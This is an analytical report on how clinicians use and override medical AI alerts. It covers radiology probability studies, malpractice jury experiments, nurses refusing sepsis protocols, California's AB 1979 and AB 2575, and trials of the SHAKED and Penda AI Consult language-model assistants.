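Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 50%. The AI, which has detected the same shadow, puts it at 30%. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so if the AI usually gives higher scores to shadows that turn out to be disease, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. The estimated weights would instead raise it to about 59%, because 30% is three times the usual rate and so is treated as further evidence of disease.

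Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by how this mistake should have affected them.

| Expected response to the AI | Share of assessments | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the answer key, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.22 across the experiment. The gains and losses, weighted by their shares, almost cancel out. The AI helped most when it was confident that a condition was absent. It did harm when it was uncertain, and when the radiologist had already confidently ruled the condition out.

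Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either the AI or a radiologist should handle most cases alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two sources properly. That may be too pessimistic for lung clots. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, the AI made 43 errors alone and radiologists made 29, but together they made only 7. One explanation is that a radiologist can check a highlighted spot on a scan and see, for example, that the supposed clot is a lymph node, whereas a 40% probability alone gives them nothing to check. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment also had only a short introduction to the AI, with 50 example X-rays, while those in the hospital study had years to learn its weaknesses.

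### What jurors make of a rejected flag

A radiologist who rejects a correct flag may have to defend that decision in court. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, so a patient's lawyer could show a jury what the radiologist dismissed. Jurors were hard on missed findings even before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that it is difficult to persuade jurors to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it for themselves.

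Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors. In the fictional case, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage.

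Nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The figure was 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions.

The same team had earlier tested whether the AI's finding affected how jurors judged a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that some participants read about a radiologist working without AI, while others read that the AI had or hadn't detected the abnormality. Jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed with it. They were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate, so a hospital could help its radiologists defend themselves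 by recording how often its software raises false alarms.

Experiments on treatment advice found a similar pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7.

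| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose. But that doctor went against normal practice as well as the AI, so the low rating may not be due to rejecting the AI alone. The doctors in the first and third rows both gave the standard dose, one on the AI's advice and the other against it. Going against the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points among Americans in 2020 and by 0.42 in 2023. The difference was 0.30 among German adults and 0.24 among German physicians, though the difference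 among physicians could be due to chance.

These ratings give doctors a reason to go along with the AI even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers in the brain-scan study, said that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you." The radiologist's caution then exposes patients to extra tests and anxiety or, in the case of lung clots, to a blood thinner they may not need.

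The threshold for acting on an alert, *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*), shows how this could happen. Suppose that missing a clot is four times as bad for the patient as treating someone who doesn't have one. The radiologist should accept any flag with more than a 20% chance of being right. If fear of a lawsuit makes a missed clot seem twice as bad to the radiologist, the threshold drops to about 11%, and the radiologist would accept flags with a 15% chance of being right, even though rejecting them would be better for patients on average. In hospital data, this would look like growing agreement with the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention liability as a possible contributor to the fall in rejections.

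Nobody has shown that it was. The mock jurors read short descriptions and heard no lawyers or opposing experts, and most real malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. The experiments measured how people judge doctors, but not whether doctors change their diagnoses as a result.

Reading every scan twice would give radiologists some legal protection, but it would take longer. Michael Bernstein, another of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to decide for itself whether the protection is worth the extra time. For lung clots, the second reading might add little time, because radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived. The software could hold back the flag until they had entered a provisional answer. Those answers would also show how often the AI changed a radiologist's mind, which the hospital's data on final diagnoses can't show.

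## Nurses who object to AI alerts, and who has the right to refuse

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI flag can sign a report that contradicts it. A nurse who disagrees with an alert may have to disobey a supervisor. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, did so over the care of an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, which appeared in February 2026, gives his account of what happened:

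1. Hart, who had worked at St. Rose Dominican Hospital for years, was helping out in the emergency department. While he listened to the ambulance report on the woman, the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis.
2. The charge nurse, who was supervising, told him to take her to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. This was the hospital's protocol.
3. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys could not cope with that much fluid and that it could end up in her lungs.
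4. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway, because of the alert. Hart refused.
5. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The article quotes nobody else who was there. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an Associated Press story from March 2025, also relies on Hart, but in its version the physician stepped in and the woman received fluids slowly. It doesn't mention dopamine, though the physician may have ordered both dopamine and fluids. AI Incident Database's *Report 6873* (2026) is a copy of the Scientific American article, so it doesn't corroborate either version.

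It is unclear from either version whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been right. If so, the mistake was in the protocol, which went straight from a possible diagnosis to a treatment that was dangerous for her. Hart's refusal was also risky, because fluids are the usual first treatment for low blood pressure in sepsis, and leaving the woman untreated could have killed her. She was safer because a physician happened to be within earshot and could order a different treatment.

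### A wearable monitor at UC Davis

In 2023 UC Davis Health, in California, introduced a wearable monitor called BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit and described it as "transformational". The small silicone sensor sits on the patient's chest and continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American that its alerts reported a change in vital signs without specifics. She often followed up on the alerts and found nothing.

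Beebe had asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly nurses had to respond to an alert. She says managers had few clear answers. They told nurses the device could help detect haemorrhagic strokes (bleeding in the brain) early. Beebe objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke, after signs the device doesn't measure, like slurred speech or difficulty waking the patient.

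The hospital stopped using BioButton after about a year. According to Beebe, it had found that nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis Health gave a milder explanation, saying that it had tested BioButton alongside its existing monitors and that the alerts offered no clear advantage. Neither Beebe nor the hospital gave figures, and Scientific American quotes no response from the manufacturer.

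Both sides still agree that BioButton added little to what nurses already knew. That may be true only of units like this one, where nurses watch very sick patients closely. On a ward where a nurse sees each patient every few hours, a continuous monitor is more likely to detect a problem before the nurse does. The hospital also made the comparison sensibly by keeping the old monitors in place, so nurses who distrusted BioButton weren't leaving patients unwatched.

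In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) extend the complaint to software that organises nurses' work. They held focus groups with nurses and closely examined three products: Timpani, which schedules staff; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and Epic's charting software. They open with a fictional nurse, Susan, whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She had asked for the night off, but all week she could find nobody with the power to override the scheduling software. During the shift, a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her with an alert about another patient. Later she corrects errors in AI-written summaries and orders.

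Wells and Park's publisher, the AI Now Institute, campaigns on these issues, and its *Expanding our AI and healthcare portfolio* calls the institute's research "action-oriented". Wells and Park argue that testing whether a tool works is not enough, because the tool can also shift power away from staff. They write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. They cite a nurses' union survey and the Scientific American article for this, so their claim does not independently support what Hart and Beebe reported.

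### The case for following the protocol

Hospitals have good reasons to avoid debating every sepsis alert. Early treatment saves lives, and a protocol lets a nurse start it before a doctor is free. A protocol also protects patients when a nurse is exhausted, inexperienced or confident in a mistaken judgment.

Software can also detect things that a nurse would miss. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) gives an example from Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise. A patient's heart rate rises over six hours from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125. Someone checking one reading at a time might react only to the last. A model could connect the trend with a borderline fever, a single episode of vomiting and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

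Nurses have information that never reaches the software. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that the record leaves out how patients walk and how they answer questions. Hart learned about the catheter by looking at the patient. Even if the record mentioned dialysis, nothing in his account suggests that the alert or the protocol factored it in.

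What the protocol requires nurses to do matters a great deal. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team there are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says that it rigorously tests and monitors its tools and that care teams make the decisions.

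If Mitchell's estimate is right, those alerts are much more reliable than most sepsis alerts, so a duty to check on the patient is easy to defend. A duty to treat is harder to defend, because a needless litre of fluid can stop a dialysis patient from breathing properly.

A supervisor who forces a nurse to carry out a protocol is imposing a hard stop, so the earlier reasoning about hard stops applies. Suppose nurses are right in 60% of the cases where they want to refuse. Forcing them then does more good than harm only if a wrong refusal is, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as a wrong treatment. If they are right in 20% of cases, a wrong refusal need only be more than a quarter as harmful as a wrong treatment. Hospitals could estimate how often nurses are right by having specialists review refusals, as researchers have done with drug alerts that doctors overrode.

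A hospital can also reduce the harm on both sides by writing known exceptions, such as dialysis, into the protocol. It could also let any nurse pause a treatment on condition that a doctor sees the patient within a few minutes, which would make routine the second opinion that Hart's patient got by luck.

### Why refusing costs a nurse more

A doctor who disagrees with a sepsis alert can dismiss it and order something else. A nurse usually can't prescribe the alternative, so refusing means withholding a treatment and persuading someone with more authority to change the order. The alert may also have become an instruction by the time it reaches the nurse. Hart was disputing the charge nurse's instruction as well as the alert.

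Some nurses can't correct the software either. Advisory Board (2024) reports on a union survey of nurses, some of whom work in hospitals where automated systems predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs. In those hospitals, 40% of the nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Of all the nurses surveyed, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Nurses who answer a union's survey about AI may be unhappier with it than most, so these percentages are a weak guide to nurses in general.

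Refusing also creates more paperwork than complying. A nurse who gives the fluids records a routine step, but one who withholds them has to explain why and note whom they told. If the patient then deteriorates, that note shows who departed from the protocol. Doctors also have to justify their overrides, but they have the authority to make that decision.

Nurses who override the software also risk discipline. Liz Ortega, a California legislator, told Capitol Weekly that health workers were in "a double bind" because their managers expected them to follow the software, but they could be blamed if it was wrong and face retaliation if they overrode it. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations, partly to demand protection from discipline for nurses who disregard automated advice.

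It is unclear how often hospitals punish nurses for this. Neither account of the Nevada incident mentions a penalty for Hart. But fear of annoying a superior can be enough to keep a nurse quiet. The nurse at UCSF who gave a boy 39 antibiotic tablets had doubts about the dose but didn't raise them because the head nurse was busy.

The unions have a financial interest, as the anaesthesiologists did with Sedasys. One company, Hippocratic AI, at first advertised its AI assistants at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a registered nurse. Mills Rodrigo (2026) explains in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that National Nurses United wants hospitals to hire more nurses instead of relying on AI, though it does not reject AI altogether. UC Davis's decision on BioButton is therefore especially useful evidence, because the hospital had praised the device and had no obvious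 motive to side with the union.

### What a union contract can do

Beebe used her right under her union contract to request a formal discussion with hospital leaders before the BioButton rollout. The discussion didn't stop the rollout, and she said she didn't get clear answers. She felt managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology.

A right to be consulted is therefore much weaker than a right to refuse, but nurses can use it before a dispute arises. If a hospital settles in advance how fast nurses must respond to an alert and which patients are exceptions, fewer nurses will have to argue about it beside a sick patient. Consultation can also improve the tool. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed software to predict which patients would develop bedsores. The hospital's chief digital transformation officer says uptake is high, partly because the nurse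 trains colleagues to use it.

### California signs one bill and vetoes another

In 2026 the California Nurses Association sponsored two bills on clinical decision support, and the legislature passed both. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575. The table compares the bills on the points most relevant to a nurse who wants to refuse.

| | AB 1979 (signed) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
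|---|---|---|
| Professional judgement | Health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve it | Workers giving direct care could override the software |
| Retaliation | No specific protection for overriding | Employers could not punish a worker solely for overriding the software or relying on it |
| Complaints | – | To the state Labor Commissioner |
| Liability | No change | A developer or hospital could not escape liability by blaming the worker for failing to override |

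AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. It bars AI from independently performing work that requires a professional licence. It defines decision support as an AI system, so alerts based on simple written rules may fall outside that definition.

Legislators had softened the bill. The May version of AB 1979 would have required facilities to make sure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The state's hospital association opposed that version, arguing in *Vote NO on AB 1979* (Farouk, 2026) that alerts and other decision support save lives. The July version calls for "reasonable steps" to keep a professional's judgement independent (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026), and the association eventually became neutral on the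 bill.

AB 1979 might not have helped Hart, had he worked in California. It protects the judgement of a licensed professional acting within their scope of practice, but the charge nurse was presumably a licensed professional too, and the law doesn't settle whose judgement prevails when two nurses disagree. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) puts this part of the package under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call", although a nurses' union had sponsored the bill.

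AB 2575 was more ambitious, and a coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans opposed it. The coalition warned in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override potentially life-saving advice. It also argued that a hospital could face liability for correcting a worker's mistake through discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine a clinician's decisions.

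That overstates what the bill would have done, at least as it stood in May. The Board of Behavioral Sciences pointed out that the bill left intact each worker's duty to meet the standard of care, and it banned only punishment based "solely" on overriding or relying on the software. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment. But the coalition had identified a real difficulty, because if a nurse overrides a correct alert and the patient dies, the override and the careless treatment are the same act, and somebody has to decide which one the hospital is punishing.

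AB 2575 would have required the Labor Commissioner to decide complaints. Newsom objected that the office would have to rule on clinical standards, which are beyond its expertise. The physician Azra Bihorac notes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that his veto message did not discuss the liability provision. A medical or nursing board could have heard the complaints instead, which would have met the governor's objection and kept the protection.

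The bill might not have protected Hart in any case. His hospital could have argued that it was disciplining him for disobeying the charge nurse, not for overriding the software. A law meant for nurses would need to protect them when they refuse to follow protocols or orders triggered by an alert.

AB 2575 would have protected workers who relied on the software as well as those who overrode it. That feature is worth keeping because a law that protected only overrides would push nurses towards rejecting advice, including good advice, just as fear of discipline pushes them towards accepting it.

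Newsom also signed SB 503, which requires developers to give hospitals a statement of a tool's intended uses and foreseeable risks, and documents on how they evaluated its performance and limitations. The law's main purpose is to prevent bias, but such documents could have contained answers to some of Beebe's questions about BioButton.

### Rules elsewhere

Most American states have no comparable law. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 state bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, of which 29 became law in 20 states. Many concern other matters, such as chatbots. The Stand describes a Washington State law, in force since June, that stops companies from passing AI off as a nurse. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would go further by putting AI decision support under a registered nurse's control.

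In Congress, Senator Markey's *Right to Override Act* applies broadly, including to people who have admitting privileges at a hospital but are not its employees, as is true of many American doctors. Nurses need the protection more, partly because they seldom have that independence from the hospital.

Federal device regulation covers the software, not the nurse's job. To qualify for the 2016 exemption, decision support must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software. Such a review is difficult when an alert gives only a score or reports an unspecified change in vital signs. But even a fully explained alert can trigger a protocol that leaves the nurse no choice, which the exemption does not address.

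Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to a right of refusal. It requires developers to design high-risk AI so that the person overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output, and can stay aware of the danger of automation bias. For AI in medical devices, the requirement will not apply before August 2027. It also concerns what the system lets the overseer do, so a nurse whose employer punishes an override would still have to rely on employment law for protection.

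### Is a clinician in the loop a failsafe?

All these rules assume that a clinician can catch the software's mistakes. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in their BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. The article argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention.

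Its example is an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, while the AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient. If the AI was right, treatment is delayed and the doctor may be liable.

In a Lancet viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints turn oversight into quick, superficial approval. The mammogram experiment described earlier supports their point about automation bias.

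One response is to remove the clinician from the decision. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites complex reasoning tests in which AI alone outperforms people using the same AI, but acknowledges that such tests don't capture the breadth or depth of clinical practice. The tests supply the relevant facts in writing, whereas in the Nevada case the decisive fact was a catheter that a nurse saw on the patient's chest.

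Review can work if hospitals give clinicians the means to do it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that names four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Hart knew his patient but had little time and no authority to change the order. By these standards, his involvement gave the hospital little oversight until the physician arrived.

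This reply accepts much of the BMJ argument. It gives hospitals more work and doesn't make the clinician a failsafe. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a sensible division of the work. Developers would document a tool's limits and validate updates, hospitals would test it locally and monitor it, and clinicians would interpret its output for the individual patient. A nurse can't inspect the training data or notice that the software has become less accurate across thousands of patients, so it makes no sense to hold the nurse responsible for either.

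There is still dispute over how much safer regulators and hospitals should consider a tool because a clinician will check it. Suppose software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 60% of the errors, so that 20 reach patients. Software that was wrong in only 20 cases would be equally safe without a check, and clinicians would not reject any of its correct advice by mistake. If rushed clinicians catch only 20% of the errors, 40 reach patients. A hospital that relies on its nurses to catch errors should therefore measure how many they catch on an ordinary night shift, and how many of their correct objections lead anyone to change the order.

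## Two language-model assistants, in an emergency department and in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians can refuse a language-model assistant much more easily than Adam Hart could refuse a sepsis protocol, often by not opening it. These assistants read the patient's record and write advice in ordinary sentences, so they can comment on almost any patient, whereas a drug alert or a sepsis score covers one danger. Researchers have tested two on real patients. Doctors at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, had to open SHAKED to get its advice. Clinicians in a chain of Kenyan clinics at first had to open AI Consult too, but it now runs automatically.

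### SHAKED: good advice that doctors stopped opening

SHAKED suggests diagnoses, treatments and scans for emergency patients. Its developers compared two parallel emergency units over four weeks, one with the software and one without, and published the results in Nature Medicine. The study covered 1,138 patients (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*). Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.077).

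Doctors also used SHAKED less as a shift went on. The odds that they would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour at work (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil attributes the falling use to fatigue. Fatigue could explain the decline within a shift, though doctors may also have fewer new patients to assess late in a shift. It can't easily explain the decline over four weeks, because doctors start their shifts no more tired in the fourth week than in the first. The longer decline looks more like novelty wearing off, or doctors finding that they seldom learned anything new from the advice, since even appropriate advice can repeat what a doctor has already decided. Doctors kept using SHAKED to some extent, and the odds that they would use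 it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

The unchanged length of stay is weak evidence of how useful the advice was when doctors read it. If SHAKED shortened the stay by 30 minutes for each patient whose doctor opened it, and doctors opened it for half their patients, the unit's average stay would fall by only 15 minutes.

The developers have made larger claims elsewhere. Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), a reposted news story, reports their claim that six months of SHAKED cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. These figures cover a longer period and partly different measures, so they don't directly contradict the study, but the story mentions no comparison group. It also describes alerts that appear unprompted on doctors' computers, and so can reach a doctor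 who would not have thought to ask. In one case, staff were preparing to treat a young woman for a stroke when the software connected her facial paralysis with dental work two weeks earlier.

### The first version of AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They treat everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure, usually with no senior colleague to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built software to help them.

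In 2019 and 2020, Penda had already added decision trees for common conditions to its medical record, alongside other efforts to improve care. Within a year, its clinicians' adherence to guidelines was above 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%. But the decision trees covered few conditions and did little to help clinicians take histories or make diagnoses.

The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, could comment on any visit. Clinicians clicked a button, chose what they wanted feedback on and received a written response from a language model. They used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and rated 85 of the responses as good or outstanding, 14 as neutral and none as harmful. The remaining case had too few notes to judge. In many cases, clinicians had not acted on advice that was correct and practical.

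In a larger safety study by Agweyu and co-workers, published in Nature Health in 2026, trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when the first version was in use. Clinicians made no change to their notes in 917 of these encounters (62%). The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final notes.

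If harmful advice had been that common in Penda's own audit, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers must have used different standards or looked at quite different cases.

The physicians also judged that the management advice as a whole matched local guidelines in all but 14 encounters, so it matched them in at least 101 of the 115 encounters with a harmful recommendation. A drug alert can likewise be correct in general but wrong for a particular patient. Checking a language model's answers against a guideline won't reveal this problem.

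However, in 118 encounters, the clinician's first note contained a risk to the patient that was completely gone by the final version. If the software was responsible for removing all of these risks and for all 67 harmful recommendations, it did more good than harm as long as the average harmful recommendation was less than about 1.8 times as serious as the average risk it removed. That is a thin margin for a safety tool. Some of the 67 may have been in the clinician's plan before the software agreed with it, which would make the balance better.

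The review therefore found both errors in the same clinics. Clinicians left most notes unchanged after advice that was usually sound, but harmful recommendations still reached the final record. A campaign to make clinicians follow the software more often would have increased their uptake of both sound and harmful advice.

### Making it run by itself

Penda rebuilt the software so that clinicians no longer had to ask it for advice. The second version, from January 2025, sends the notes written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in the visit. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

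| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which they can open or leave |
| Red | Possible danger | A pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing |

A red alert is still a soft stop, because the clinician can acknowledge it and change nothing.

**Timing** took several attempts. Penda first considered checking the notes when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. The final version runs when the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves to another. In testing, if a red alert appeared while a clinician was halfway through the next field, acknowledging it set off a check of the unfinished text, which produced another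 red alert, and so on. Engineers had to stop the software from treating an acknowledgement as a finished entry.

Penda set the threshold for a red alert mostly by writing examples of red, yellow and green cases into the instructions that the model receives with every patient. Missing vital signs count as red because clinicians need them to choose tests sensibly. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' work too drastically, so Penda relaxed that threshold. It also stopped the software from asking for tests that its clinics don't offer.

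Even the green tick has a purpose. Without it, clinicians waited in case a yellow or red response was still on its way.

Speed became a problem only after the launch. Penda staff who sat in with clinicians at every clinic saw that responses were arriving too late to use, because so many requests were going out at once. Engineers rewrote the code and got the average response time below three seconds. Penda also chose GPT-4o over models that reason at length before answering, because it judged that clinicians would not read slower advice, however good it was.

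Some clinicians unintentionally delayed the software's checks by writing up the visit afterwards, so the patient might already have the medicine by the time it received the prescription. Penda coached them to type during the visit, which was a major change for some.

### A comparison group that never saw its alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, 57 Penda clinicians worked with the new version and 49 worked without it. Penda assigned them at random within each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579.

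For the comparison group, the software ran in **shadow mode**. It checked every visit and recorded the colours it would have shown, but displayed nothing. The Boston hospitals ran Epic's sepsis model silently to see how accurate it was. Penda also used the hidden alerts to learn what clinicians do when no alert appears.

Its main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the visit was red. If a clinician changes the plan after a red alert, the software checks again, and the alert may turn yellow or green.

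At the start, 35% to 40% of visits were left in red in both groups, so the alerts were making almost no difference. Shadow mode made it possible to see this. In the comparison group, 45% to 50% of visits had a red result at the first check of some part of the visit and about 40% at the last. Some red results therefore cleared without an alert, presumably because the clinician went on to write something that met the software's criteria. A clinic that tracked only the clinicians with the tool would have credited the alerts with those changes as well.

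In shadow mode, software may also identify a real danger without anyone seeing the warning. This is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the warnings help, as was true here, and when someone reviews the serious cases afterwards.

### Coaching and league tables

Penda's quality team reviewed the red alerts, thought most of them were good and decided that the clinicians needed persuading. From March it did three things:

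- Respected colleagues in each clinic, along with branch managers, explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached people individually. Training sessions used real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert.
- Penda tracked each clinician's left-in-red rate and told them which tenth of their peers they fell into. Many were surprised by where they stood.
- Managers publicly recognised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

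The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The software was made faster shortly before the coaching, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop. Some clinicians had reasonably been ignoring advice that arrived after they needed it.

More than half of the 20-point gap seems to come from alerts that never appeared. By the end, only 35% of the AI group's visits had a red result at the first check, at least 10 points fewer than in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues conclude that the clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes, but the clinicians may also have learned what to type to prevent an alert. Recording a full set of vital signs to avoid an alert improves the visit, while adding a stock phrase to the notes only prevents the alert.

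The coaching didn't work for everyone. The most compliant tenth of clinicians went from leaving at least a few visits in red to leaving almost none, but the rate for clinicians at the 90th percentile got worse again towards the end. These clinicians may have stopped reading the alerts, or the software may handle their patients or habits badly, but we can't tell which from the rate alone.

### Did fewer red alerts mean better care?

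To check, 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the AI group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | February, before the coaching | March and April, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
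| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Before the coaching, the 4.3% reduction in treatment errors was too small to distinguish from chance. Afterwards the reduction was a clear 12.7%, and about one visit in 14 avoided a treatment error. These two results are not strong evidence that the coaching helped, because the difference between them has a P value of about 0.07, going by the published intervals, and the reduction in testing errors was slightly smaller after the coaching than before it.

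The figures imply that the reviewing physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Some of these errors were omissions, such as not advising the patient when to return. When two physicians reviewed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only modestly better than chance (kappa 0.22).

The raters were also judging care from the clinicians' notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. Raters would therefore count care that was given but not written down as an error more often in the group without AI Consult.

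When language models scored the same notes, their ratings showed larger improvements than the physicians' ratings did. Those from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors. Clinicians had spent weeks revising their notes until GPT-4o stopped flagging problems, so a related model would be expected to score those notes well, which makes the physicians' lower figure better evidence.

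OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who scored the visits and helped analyse the results. Of the 18 authors, 17 work for OpenAI or Penda, so they had reasons to want a good result. Random assignment and blinded scoring protect against some of the bias this could cause, but not all of it. The authors also published several unfavourable results, including the tool's early failure to change what clinicians did.

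A green tick could also mislead a clinician who took it to mean "correct". Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits left in green, compared with 68% of those left in red. The tick could give a clinician the same kind of reassurance that the barcode scan gave the nurse at UCSF.

Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the comparison group. With one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits, each avoided error took roughly 48 extra minutes of a clinician's time. That is well worth the time if the error would have harmed someone, but not if it was a missing line in the notes.

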